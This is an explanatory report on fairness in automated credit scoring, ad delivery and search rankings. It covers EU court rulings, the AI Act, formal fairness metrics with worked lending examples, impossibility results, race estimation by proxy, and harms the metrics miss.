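In the first case, C-634/21, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights of the variables secret. It argued, much as the Estonian scoring company had, that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, since the lender does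 not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency does not decide on the loan.

The second case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had calculated her credit rating automatically. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the rating. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how the rating would have changed if her data had been different. If it claimed that the details were a trade secret, it had to give them to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

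Such an explanation might show the second applicant in the earlier scorecard that she would have scored 40 points more if she had attended the first applicant's college. She could then challenge the use of that variable. She still could not tell whether it lowered black applicants' scores more often than white applicants', because finding that out requires data on many people.

The EU's AI Act would require developers to examine that question in advance. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", except those that detect fraud. It also classes recruitment systems that place targeted job ads as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Before first using a credit-scoring system, lenders must also assess how it could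 affect people's fundamental rights.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring. Meanwhile, the GDPR and discrimination law continue to apply to lenders. The AI Act requires developers to look for bias but does not specify a fairness metric or set a maximum gap between groups.

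## What the standard fairness metrics measure in these cases

The EU's AI Act will require developers to check credit models for bias. To do this, they have to choose a fairness metric, and the same model can pass one metric and fail another.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same loan, and 80 in A and 60 in B would repay it. The lender predicts perfectly who would repay and approves exactly those people. In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, Y is 1 for someone who would repay, and Ŷ is 1 for someone the lender approves.

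### Comparing groups

**Demographic parity** means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

This lender fails, because it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

**The four-fifths ratio** tolerates a gap as long as the lower approval rate is at least 80% of the higher one:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) ≥ 0.8

The lender fails again, with a ratio of 0.75. It could pass by approving four more people in group B, all of whom would default, or by refusing five people in group A who would repay.

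**Equal opportunity** means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

**Equalised odds** means that the same also holds for people who would default:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender passes both, since it approves every good payer and no defaulter in either group.

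Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed these two metrics because they thought demographic parity had serious flaws. A lender can equalize approval rates while selecting one group at random. For example, it could approve the 80 applicants in group A who would repay and 80 random applicants from group B, of whom about 48 would repay and 32 would default. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' repayment rates differ.

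**Calibration** applies to scores. If S is the lender's estimate of the chance of repayment, people with the same score should repay at the same rate in both groups, and that rate should match the score:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

The perfect lender passes because it gives everyone a score of 1 or 0. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied would probably have failed, because scores built from its data predicted risk inaccurately for black borrowers and for women.

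All these formulas use only the decision or score, the outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics "oblivious" because they don't use the variables behind a decision. Two lenders that approve the same people get the same result, even if one used college default rates, as Earnest did, and the other used only payment records. The metrics can reveal a gap but not whether a proxy caused it.

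### Why a lender cannot satisfy every metric

Real lenders make mistakes. Suppose this one refuses some good payers and approves some defaulters:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 72 of 80 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity. It also satisfies what *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls predictive parity, because approved applicants repay equally often in both groups. But it fails equalised odds, because a defaulter in group A is much more likely to get a loan than one in group B.

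Chouldechova's equation shows why. Applied to lending, it reads:

share of defaulters approved = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here p is the share of the group that would repay, v is the share of approved applicants who repay, and t is the share of good payers who get approval. With v and t both at 0.9, the share of defaulters approved is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for group A and 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 for group B. If v and t are equal across groups and p is not, this share must differ between groups unless the lender approves no defaulters.

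The lender could cut the share of defaulters it approves in group A to 15% by approving only three of the 20. Then 96% of approved applicants in A would repay, compared with 90% in B, and the lender would have a reason to charge group B more.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind the software replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct, and they were almost certain to occur together because 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

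Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their conditions are that the scores are calibrated, that good payers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too. Let r be the average score of good payers and q the average score of defaulters. Calibrated scores must average 0.8 across group A and 0.6 across group B:

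0.8r + 0.2q = 0.8

0.6r + 0.4q = 0.6

The only solution is r = 1 and q = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal repayment rates. If 70% of each group would repay, a lender could give everyone a score of 0.7 and meet all three conditions, though the scores would be useless for choosing between applicants. Nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The theorem applies to human loan officers as much as to software.

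Equal repayment rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. In the earlier example of thin credit files, the two groups were equally creditworthy, but good payers with thin files still got lower estimates. A lender could narrow that gap by collecting better data, but in the 80 and 60 example even perfect data would leave the approval rates unequal.

Hardt and colleagues show how to turn a score into decisions that satisfy equalised odds, by using cut-offs that differ by group and making some decisions at random. In the example with mistakes, the lender could still approve 54 good payers in group B but approve 16 of its defaulters instead of six, to match the 40% of defaulters approved in group A. The lender would have to use each applicant's group in the decision, which US law forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex.

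### Comparing individuals

**Individual fairness** means treating similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express it as:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the purpose of the loan, from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the chance of each possible decision for x, and D is the difference between the two sets of chances. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

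A lender with a strict cut-off will usually fail to treat similar applicants similarly. The lender in the earlier scorecard example rejects an applicant with 579 points and accepts one with 580, so two nearly identical people have approval probabilities of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues would have the lender randomise, so that the probability of approval rises gradually with the score. A lender might struggle to explain to a rejected applicant that someone with the same score got the loan by luck.

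The idea came partly from online advertising for credit. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2010 newspaper report that Capital One used a tracking company's data, which sorted people into 66 groups, to decide which credit cards to show new visitors to its website. Under their proposal, visitors who were similar for the purposes of credit would have similar chances of seeing each card.

Whether a system counts as fair under this definition depends on how d measures similarity. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) uses job applicants to illustrate the difficulty of choosing a measure. Someone has to put a number on the distance between an applicant with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's degree when both have a year's experience.

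Individual fairness does not guarantee equal results for groups. Suppose the distance d between two people is 0 if both would repay or both would default, and 1 otherwise. The perfect lender then satisfies individual fairness but still has a 20-point gap in approval rates between the groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness ensures demographic parity only if the groups as a whole are close together on the chosen distance measure.

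**Counterfactual fairness**, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, means that a person would get the same decision if they had belonged to the other group:

Pr(Ŷ(A) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = Pr(Ŷ(B) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

X is what the lender knows about the person, and Ŷ(A) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group A. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) classes this as a form of individual fairness that compares a person with a similar one, their own "counterfactual self".

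The test covers more than changing the name on an application, because belonging to another group might also have changed a person's schooling, neighbourhood and savings. Suppose that 20 of the 40 defaulters in group B would have repaid if they had grown up in group A, because their families would have had more money. The perfect lender refuses these 20 but would have approved them as members of A, so it fails the test.

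Checking this requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's finances. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that different causal structures can produce identical data. This is a serious obstacle, because two experts could fit different models to the same records and reach opposite conclusions.

### Comparing places in a ranking

Rankings have no single yes-or-no decision. In 2018 Singh and Joachims proposed **fairness of exposure**, which measures the attention each group receives. One version requires attention to be proportional to relevance:

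exposure(A) / relevance(A) = exposure(B) / relevance(B)

Analysts often set the exposure of position j at 1 / log₂(1 + j), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 for the first four positions.

Suppose a website ranks four borrowers for investors by their chance of repayment. The first two, from group A, have chances of 81% and 80%, and the next two, from group B, have chances of 79% and 78%. Group A's average exposure is 0.82 and group B's is 0.47. Group A gets 75% more exposure, although its average chance of repayment is only about 2.5% higher. The list fails the test even though its order is correct. The site could pass by varying the order between investors so that borrowers from group B sometimes come first.

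### The data that each field can supply

To apply these metrics, an analyst needs some combination of a decision, a true outcome, a relevant population and group labels.

Credit scoring supplies most of what the standard fairness metrics need. The lender records each decision, the population is the people who applied, and repayment is an outcome that matters to everyone involved. This population leaves out people who never applied because they never saw an ad. The main gap is that the lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, define the outcome as whether an applicant would repay if approved, which nobody observes for refused applicants.

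In the example with mistakes, the lender can see that 90% of approved applicants in each group repay, so it can check predictive parity. It cannot check equal opportunity, because that also depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid. If 18 of the 40 people it refused in group B would have repaid, instead of six, it would have approved only 54 of 72 good payers, or 75%, but its records would be the same. Researchers can estimate how many would have repaid only with outside evidence, such as the repayments on other debts that Blattner and Nelson used.

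Whether a borrower defaults also depends on the interest rate the lender sets, because a loan at 12% is harder to repay than the same loan at 8%. If group B is charged higher rates, those rates may cause some of its defaults.

**Ad delivery** involves a decision, but people disagree about which outcome should count as the true one. A platform predicts clicks, while an employer wants qualified applicants and the user may want a better job. If the outcome is a click, calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain, means that predicted click rates are equally accurate for men and women.

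Calibration would not have detected the skew in either of the earlier auction examples. Even if the predicted click rates were correct, the job ad reached only men.

Equal opportunity would detect the problem in both cases, because every man who would have clicked saw the ad and no woman who would have clicked did. But the platform cannot measure it without showing some ads at random, since people cannot click on an ad they never see.

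There is also no settled population to compare against. Meta's variance metric is a version of demographic parity that uses the selected audience's recent impressions as its baseline, but other baselines are reasonable. The state agency in *Into the Unknown* wanted the audience for its small-business help ads to match the state's population, which was half women. In 2023, women owned 39% of US businesses. In the agency's original click campaign, women received 45% of the impressions that went to users with a known label, which is below their share of the population but above their share of business ownership.

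Individual fairness has a further problem in auctions. Imana and colleagues cite work by Dwork and Ilvento showing that a system made of fair parts can be unfair as a whole. An employer and a retailer might each give the same treatment to people who are similar for its own purposes, but if the retailer outbids the employer for women, women still see fewer job ads.

**Search** often has no true outcome. In Sweeney's study, an analyst might want to use whether the person had an arrest record, but many people can share one name. Demographic parity needs no outcome, so it is the easiest metric to apply, but the result still depends on what the analyst counts. On the Reuters site, 60% of Instant Checkmate's ads beside black-identifying names and 48% of those beside white-identifying names suggested an arrest. The ratio is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths test. Counting the ads that did not suggest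 an arrest gives 40% and 52%, a ratio of 0.78, which fails. The second calculation follows the usual practice of comparing rates of the favourable outcome.

For image results, the verdict depends on whether the baseline is reality or equality. Recruiting sites come closer to credit, because they can observe which candidates recruiters later contact or hire. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe a test that LinkedIn applies to neighbouring places in a ranking:

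LOT(a, b) = average of (relevance of the higher person − relevance of the lower person)

The average covers pairs in which someone from group a ranks directly above someone from group b. A negative value means the site tends to place people from group a above more relevant people from group b. The test depends on an independent measure of relevance. If "relevant" means that a recruiter made contact, the test may miss a biased ranking, because a high position itself makes contact more likely.

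### When group membership is an estimate

Every group metric also requires data on who belongs to which group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that complete data are often unavailable and that inferring groups adds error. US lenders generally may not collect data on applicants' race outside mortgage lending, so regulators have estimated it. The CFPB used BISG in its 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement.

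Analysts often assign each person to their most likely race and then calculate the metric as usual. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An analyst who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B.

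| Lender's policy | True gap in approvals | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The labelling errors are correlated with approval, because the members of B whom the analyst mislabels as A live in the rich neighbourhood, where approval is more likely. Their approvals count towards A's rate.

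The last column uses an alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, in which each person counts partly towards each group:

approval rate of group A = Σ pᵢŶᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to A, so an applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. The weighted estimate is correct if the lender treats the groups alike within each neighbourhood. It overstates the gap if members of B do better than their neighbours from A, as in the second policy. It understates the gap if the lender treats members of B worse than those neighbours, which is the discrimination an auditor would most want to find.

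Chen and colleagues estimated race from location alone for about 17 million mortgage applications and compared the results of both methods with those from self-reported race. Assigning each applicant the most likely race overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by the probability of each race understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a race from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants without a label, which rose from 6.5% to 63%.

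### Bounds instead of a single number

Kallus and colleagues prove that no method can recover the true gap from such data without further assumptions, unless the proxies predict either group or outcome perfectly. An analyst can instead calculate every gap that is consistent with the records. If a share p of a neighbourhood belongs to group A and the lender approves a share q of the neighbourhood, the share that is both in A and approved must satisfy:

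max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share in A and approved ≤ min(p, q)

Under the second policy in the table, the lender approves 73 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 27 in the poor one. Between 43 and 70 of those approved in the rich neighbourhood could belong to group A, and between none and 27 of those approved in the poor one. Group A's approval rate therefore lies between 43% and 97%. Since the lender approves 100 people in total, group B's rate would be 57% in the first case and 3% in the second, so the gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of B to 94 points in favour of A. Under the first policy, where neighbourhood determines the decision completely, the same calculation gives a gap of exactly 40 points.

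Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using county and income as proxies for race. The bounds contained the true gap in every case, but they were wide and always included zero. The data had no surnames, so the test could not use BISG, which might have produced narrower bounds. Wide bounds give a regulator reason not to build a case on a single estimate.

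### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Many audits use a regression, which can adjust for other differences between people. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested what happens when estimated race replaces reported race. They matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code.

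| Race used in the regression | Black–white gap in monthly premium | Gap after adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the voter | $2.66 | $1.74 |
| Estimated from names and ZIP code | $3.42 | $2.27 |

Mislabelling had two opposing effects on the estimated gap. About 22% of the people labelled black were white, and 11% of those labelled white were black. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced the unadjusted gap to $1.71. But the errors also varied with the racial make-up and wealth of ZIP codes, which were related to premiums, and this widened the estimated gap by more than the mixing narrowed it. The premiums varied only by place, age and sex, so this was a hard test for a method that relies on place. An auditor without reported race could not have known which effect was larger.

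Xin and colleagues also describe two methods from 2025 that address such errors. McCartan and colleagues' BIRDiE compares people with different surnames in the same place. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded traits. If so, a difference in approval rates between surnames can reveal a difference between races. The assumption would fail if surnames also reflected family wealth within a racial group. Elzayn and colleagues calculate bounds on racial differences in tax audits instead of a single estimate.

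An auditor who has only proxies for group membership can also use them despite their errors, but must know how common those errors are. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies this approach for models that should be accurate or calibrated for many overlapping groups, such as white women over 40.

LinkedIn already uses estimated race to measure fairness. About 6% of its US members have stated their race. LinkedIn randomly changes about 5% of these answers to protect privacy, then combines the full set with BISG probabilities for other members. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the results of the system being tested. The teams exchange encrypted data, and the software decrypts only the totals for each group.

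Osoba and colleagues report no significant racial disparity in either the LinkedIn system that ranks members or the one that recommends items to them. However, these tests could have missed disparities. LinkedIn uses the weighted method, which can understate gaps. It also counts a disparity as significant only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, although two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. The test of member rankings combined black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, which could have hidden a disadvantage for one of them.

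The result also depends on the exact formula. LinkedIn's version of the false positive rate divides the number of false positives by everyone in the group, while the standard formula divides it by only the people with a negative outcome. For the lender that made mistakes, LinkedIn's version would give 8% for group A and 6% for group B, compared with 40% and 15% under the standard formula.

Advertisers face similar uncertainty about the labels they get from platforms. According to *Into the Unknown*, platforms do not publish the accuracy of these labels, and outside audits have produced conflicting results. Some earlier research found that data brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin toss.

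### What each metric can detect

The table assumes that the analyst has reliable group labels for the metrics that compare groups.

| Metric | Credit | Ad delivery | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and four-fifths ratio | Unequal approval rates, whatever the cause | Skew relative to a chosen population | Unequal shares of results, or of harmful ads, relative to a chosen baseline |
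| Equal opportunity and equalised odds | Unequal treatment of good payers or defaulters, if outside evidence covers refused applicants | Interested people who miss an ad, if the platform shows some ads at random | Relevant job candidates whom a site leaves out of the top results; usually nothing for names or images |
| Calibration | Scores that are too high or too low for one group | Wrong click predictions, but not skew from correct predictions or higher prices | Wrong predictions of relevance |
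| Individual fairness | Different decisions for similar applicants, given an agreed measure of similarity | Different chances of seeing one ad for similar users | Very different ranks for similar candidates |
| Counterfactual fairness | Effects of group membership, including through savings or schooling, given a causal model | Effects of race or sex on who sees an ad, given a causal model | Effects of a person's race or sex on results about them, given a causal model |
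| Fairness of exposure | Unequal attention where a site ranks borrowers for investors | Little beyond demographic parity, since each auction picks one ad | Attention out of proportion to relevance |

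## Harms that the metrics miss, and proposals to capture them

Demographic parity gives the same result for a scholarship ad and a scam if both reach the same people. It compares how often groups see something, on the assumption that seeing it is good for them. The other standard metrics also depend on assumptions about what a decision is worth, who belongs to a group, and where one decision ends and the next begins. Better data can replace some of these assumptions, but others involve a moral or legal choice.

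### Offers that may leave people worse off

Suppose 60% of group B and 40% of group A see an ad for a loan, and one viewer in 100 takes the loan. If the loan costs $200 less than the borrower's alternative, the ad saves the average member of B $1.20 and the average member of A $0.80. If the loan costs $200 more, the ad costs them those amounts instead, but the gap in exposure is still 20 percentage points. The same loan can help someone whom banks refuse and overcharge someone who could have borrowed from a bank.

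In their 2024 audit, Imana and colleagues considered it a possible harm to show black users relatively more ads from for-profit colleges, because of concern that some of these colleges leave graduates in financial difficulty. But a college with poor average results could still be worthwhile for someone who would not otherwise study.

In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) measured exposure to unwelcome ads directly. They recorded the ads that 132 American Facebook users saw on their computers over three months, sorted more than 32,000 of them into categories and asked the users which ones they disliked. The categories users disliked most, which the researchers called "problematic", were deceptive ads, clickbait, ads for products that Facebook bans, and ads on sensitive subjects such as gambling and high-risk finance.

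Problematic ads made up 12% of the average participant's ads. The share was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people. Among ads that advertisers had aimed at all US adults, the difference was 7.7 points, which Ali and colleagues attribute to Facebook's delivery system. Competition could also contribute, because scam ads would win more auctions for older people if other advertisers bid less to reach that group.

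The share of ads that were problematic was 6.4 points lower for women than for other participants, mainly because women saw fewer financial ads. They may have avoided bad loans or missed good ones. The researchers acknowledge that the financial category may include useful products, so their measure cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

An analyst can replace exposure with an estimate of what the decision is worth to the person. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes fairness scores based on this quantity, and the version that requires equality is:

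E[V | J = j, G = A] = E[V | J = j, G = B]

V is the value of the decision to the person, and J is a trait that justifies treating people differently, such as the ability to repay. The formula can count a bad offer as a loss, but someone still has to estimate V. To estimate V for the loan ad, a platform could show the ad to a random half of an audience and later compare the two halves' debts.

Approval can also harm a borrower. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose 15 points (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150). A lender that approves such applicants to equalise approval rates would, on average, lower the credit scores of the people it meant to help. In a simulation with the credit scores of black and white Americans, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) found that fairness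 constraints did not benefit the black group as one might hope. Lending under equal opportunity stayed much closer to the best level than lending under demographic parity did. The constraints might do more good where lenders are too cautious, for example because a default costs them ten times what a repaid loan earns.

### Fair advertisers and an unfair auction

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that advertisers who are each fair can produce an unfair result when they compete for the same ad space. Their theorem covers any two tasks, such as selling household goods and filling a job, provided that each has a nontrivial measure of how similar people are. Whatever rule picks the winner when both advertisers want the space, they can choose viewers in ways that satisfy individual fairness separately but violate it together.

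Suppose a household-goods seller bids for a person with probability p, an employer bids with probability p′, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Then:

Pr(person sees the job ad) = (1 − p) × p′

An employer and a seller are bidding to show ads to two women. The women are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each with probability 0.5. One has a new baby, and the seller bids for her with probability 0.8 and for the other woman with probability 0.2. The seller's bidding is fair for its own purposes if the women differ enough as customers. But because the seller wins whenever both bid, the mother sees the job ad 10% of the time and the other woman sees it 40% of the time.

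The theorem shows that such combinations exist, not that every pair of fair advertisers creates one. If the seller had bid equally often for both women, for example, the women would have had the same chance of seeing the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common in practice, and cite Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that competition for women's attention could explain why fewer women saw the STEM ad.

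Under one proposed remedy, the platform first picks one advertiser at random and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both women would see the job ad 25% of the time. However, more ad spaces would stay empty. In this example, the share filled would fall from 75% to 50%, and the seller would lose half its showings.

Testing the final audience instead of each advertiser's bids would detect an overall gap between men and women, but it could miss a gap between mothers and other women. Suppose half of the women are new mothers, and the seller bids for men with probability 0.2. Men see the job ad 40% of the time and women 25%. If the employer raises its probability of bidding for women to 0.8, the average for women also reaches 40%. The job ad now satisfies demographic parity, although mothers see it 16% of the time and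 other women 64%. An analyst could find this gap only by checking parents separately, and employers may not be allowed to collect information about who is a parent.

The same problem arises when people apply to several lenders but need only one loan. Suppose two applicants have a 30% and a 20% chance of approval at every lender, and a gap of up to 10 points counts as fair. If two lenders decide independently, the chances of at least one approval are 51% and 36%, a gap of 15 points. With 20 lenders, the gap almost disappears. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that adding another fair lender keeps the whole system fair if the new lender gives each applicant at least a 50% chance of approval, and the existing lenders are fair in combination and together give each applicant at least a 50% chance of a loan.

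Group metrics can wrongly flag a combination of lenders as unfair. Suppose half of the good payers in group A have a 100% chance of approval at each lender and half have a 50% chance, while all good payers in group B have a 75% chance. Each lender satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 75% of good payers in both groups. If they all apply to two lenders that decide independently, 87.5% of good payers in A and 93.75% in B get at least one approval. The combined system therefore fails equal opportunity, even though individuals' chances are closer together than at either lender alone.

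### Equality by making people worse off

In 2023 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued that many methods for achieving parity "level down", meaning that they close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, or even by harming every group. If a lender approves 90% of good payers in group A and 70% in group B, it can satisfy equal opportunity by refusing more good payers from A, without approving any more applicants from B.

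Meta's VRS often showed the hair product ad to fewer people in both groups. In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which fairness rules for ads risked the same result unless they also kept total impressions from falling. They suggest adding that condition to VRS.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ m for every group g

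If m were 85%, the lender would have to approve more good payers in B but could leave A at 90%. Someone has to choose m, and the rule would allow the remaining gap of 5 points whatever its cause.

Defenders of parity reply that a person can have a moral complaint about unequal treatment even if ending it would benefit nobody, for example when a lender checks one group's records carelessly. On this view, a gap between groups may be evidence of a wrong, although making the better-off group worse off is seldom the right remedy.

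Parity metrics may not express that complaint accurately. Holm argued in 2022 that some of them apply the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness. Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle requires equal chances for individuals, whereas the metrics only equalise ratios across populations. A lender could approve 90% of good payers in both groups and still give some of them no chance, by always refusing the same kind of person.

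The levelling-down objection also depends on whether the good is scarce. Refusing a loan to a borrower in group A who would repay it does not make a loan available to someone in group B. But if an employer can interview only ten people, interviewing more from one group means interviewing fewer from the other.

### Small skews across many decisions

Suppose getting a job offer takes five stages, starting with seeing the ad, and women pass each stage at 90% of men's rate. Every stage satisfies the four-fifths test, but the ratios multiply, so women's chance of getting an offer is only 59% (0.9⁵) of men's.

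If women receive 10% fewer impressions of each of 100 job ads, they receive 10% fewer impressions overall, so skews in separate ads do not multiply. Skews in opposite directions cancel out. The harm depends on whether the same people miss out each time. Suppose ten job ads each reach half of all women. If each ad reaches a different random half, only about one woman in 1,000 sees none of them. If every ad reaches the same half, the other half sees none. A metric that checks one ad at a time gives the same result in both cases.

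The panel study comes closest to measuring accumulation, because Ali and colleagues calculated problematic ads as a share of all the ads each participant saw. Some participants' shares were more than three times the median. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the deceptive impressions, while 80% of the neutral impressions were spread across 60.

Personalisation can make such exposure self-reinforcing. Reuters reported in November 2025, in an article reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, that internal Meta documents describe users who click on scam ads as likely to see more of them. Meta said the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Even if the total fell, the remaining ads could still be concentrated on people who had clicked before.

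In lending, an early mistake can become permanent. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a mainstream bank and a bank that makes expensive subprime loans. Minority and majority borrowers are equally creditworthy on average, but the mainstream bank initially misjudges how much risk varies within the minority group. Its strict limit on possible losses then stops it from lending to that group, so it never collects the repayment records that would correct the mistake. In the model, a modest subsidy or partial guarantee lets the bank start lending and collect those records. This mathematical result doesn't show how often the trap occurs, but it is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that thin credit files make scores less precise.

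Demographic parity would show a gap in approval rates between groups at a mainstream bank on a given day, but not whether the gap will last. To find out, an analyst would have to follow the same applicants over time. To add up skew across ads, searches and loans, the analyst would also need records that different companies hold and a way to compare the harms, such as deciding how many missed job ads are as bad as one refused loan.

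### Whether a depiction can have a score

An auditor who counts arrest ads must choose a denominator. In Sweeney's study, the racial gap on google.com was modest when arrest ads were measured as a share of Instant Checkmate's ads, but tenfold when they were measured as a share of the names searched. The second measure is closer to the harm because it includes people who were not insulted because their names brought up no ad.

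Equal rates would not be enough, because Google could achieve them by showing ads suggesting an arrest record just as often beside white-identifying names as beside Black-identifying ones, which would insult more people and help none. A limit on how often such ads appear beside anyone's name would avoid this.

Counts also don't measure how bad each depiction is. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists humiliation, stigma and self-censorship as harms that are hard to quantify. An auditor could ask people from the depicted group to rate the ads, or test how the ads change viewers' beliefs. Rohrbach and colleagues ran a similar test of beliefs and found that pages of male politicians led viewers to underestimate women's share of seats. The two methods can give different results, because an ad may humiliate the person named in it without changing any viewer's beliefs.

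*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that researchers often choose a test before specifying what unfairness means in the setting they are studying, which makes the results hard to interpret. If an ad suggests that a named person has an arrest record, the harm might be a false suggestion, an insult or a lost job. Researchers could check arrest records to see whether the suggestion is false, ask the people named whether they feel insulted, and run an experiment with employers to see whether the ad affects hiring. In a 2023 study of software that labels photographs, Katzman and colleagues found that no single method of measurement was definitive, and that reducing one type of representational harm could conflict with reducing another.

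The best reply is that an imperfect score is often enough to show a problem. People can object to a tenfold difference in arrest ads without measuring exactly how humiliating the ads are. This reply is weaker for the search for "black girls" that returned pornography, because the objection to those results does not depend on a comparison with any other group.

### People placed in the wrong group

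A white user whom Facebook labeled as having an African-American affinity would have missed housing ads that excluded people with that label. An auditor who groups users by their actual race would count this person as a white user who missed the ads, which would make the gap between black and white users look smaller.

In Speicher and colleagues' data, 83% of the matched black voters had Facebook's label. They were about seven times as likely to have it as other voters, which implies a rate of roughly 12% among the others. An ad that excluded people with the label would then be open to 17% of black voters and about 88% of other voters. The gap is about 71 points by actual race but 100 points by Facebook's label, since nobody with the label could see the ad. Reporting both figures would reveal the harm to people Facebook had mislabelled.

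The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued in 2020 that European law could protect such people through the idea of discrimination by association, under which someone can bring a claim if a firm treats them worse because of their connection to a protected group, whether or not they belong to it. Users would then not have to reveal their ethnicity or sexual orientation to complain.

A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice supports part of this argument. An electricity company in Bulgaria had mounted meters in a mostly Roma district at least six metres above the ground, too high for people to read easily, while it mounted them at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A non-Roma shopkeeper in the district complained, and the Court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too.

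That case concerned a whole district known for its Roma population, whereas an advertising platform may connect someone with a group through a few Likes. If every weak connection counted, almost any ad targeted by interest could lead to a claim, because most interests are more common in some groups than in others. A court would have to decide how strong the association must be. The idea also fits a label such as "African-American affinity" better than it fits a click prediction made without assigning people to an ethnic group.

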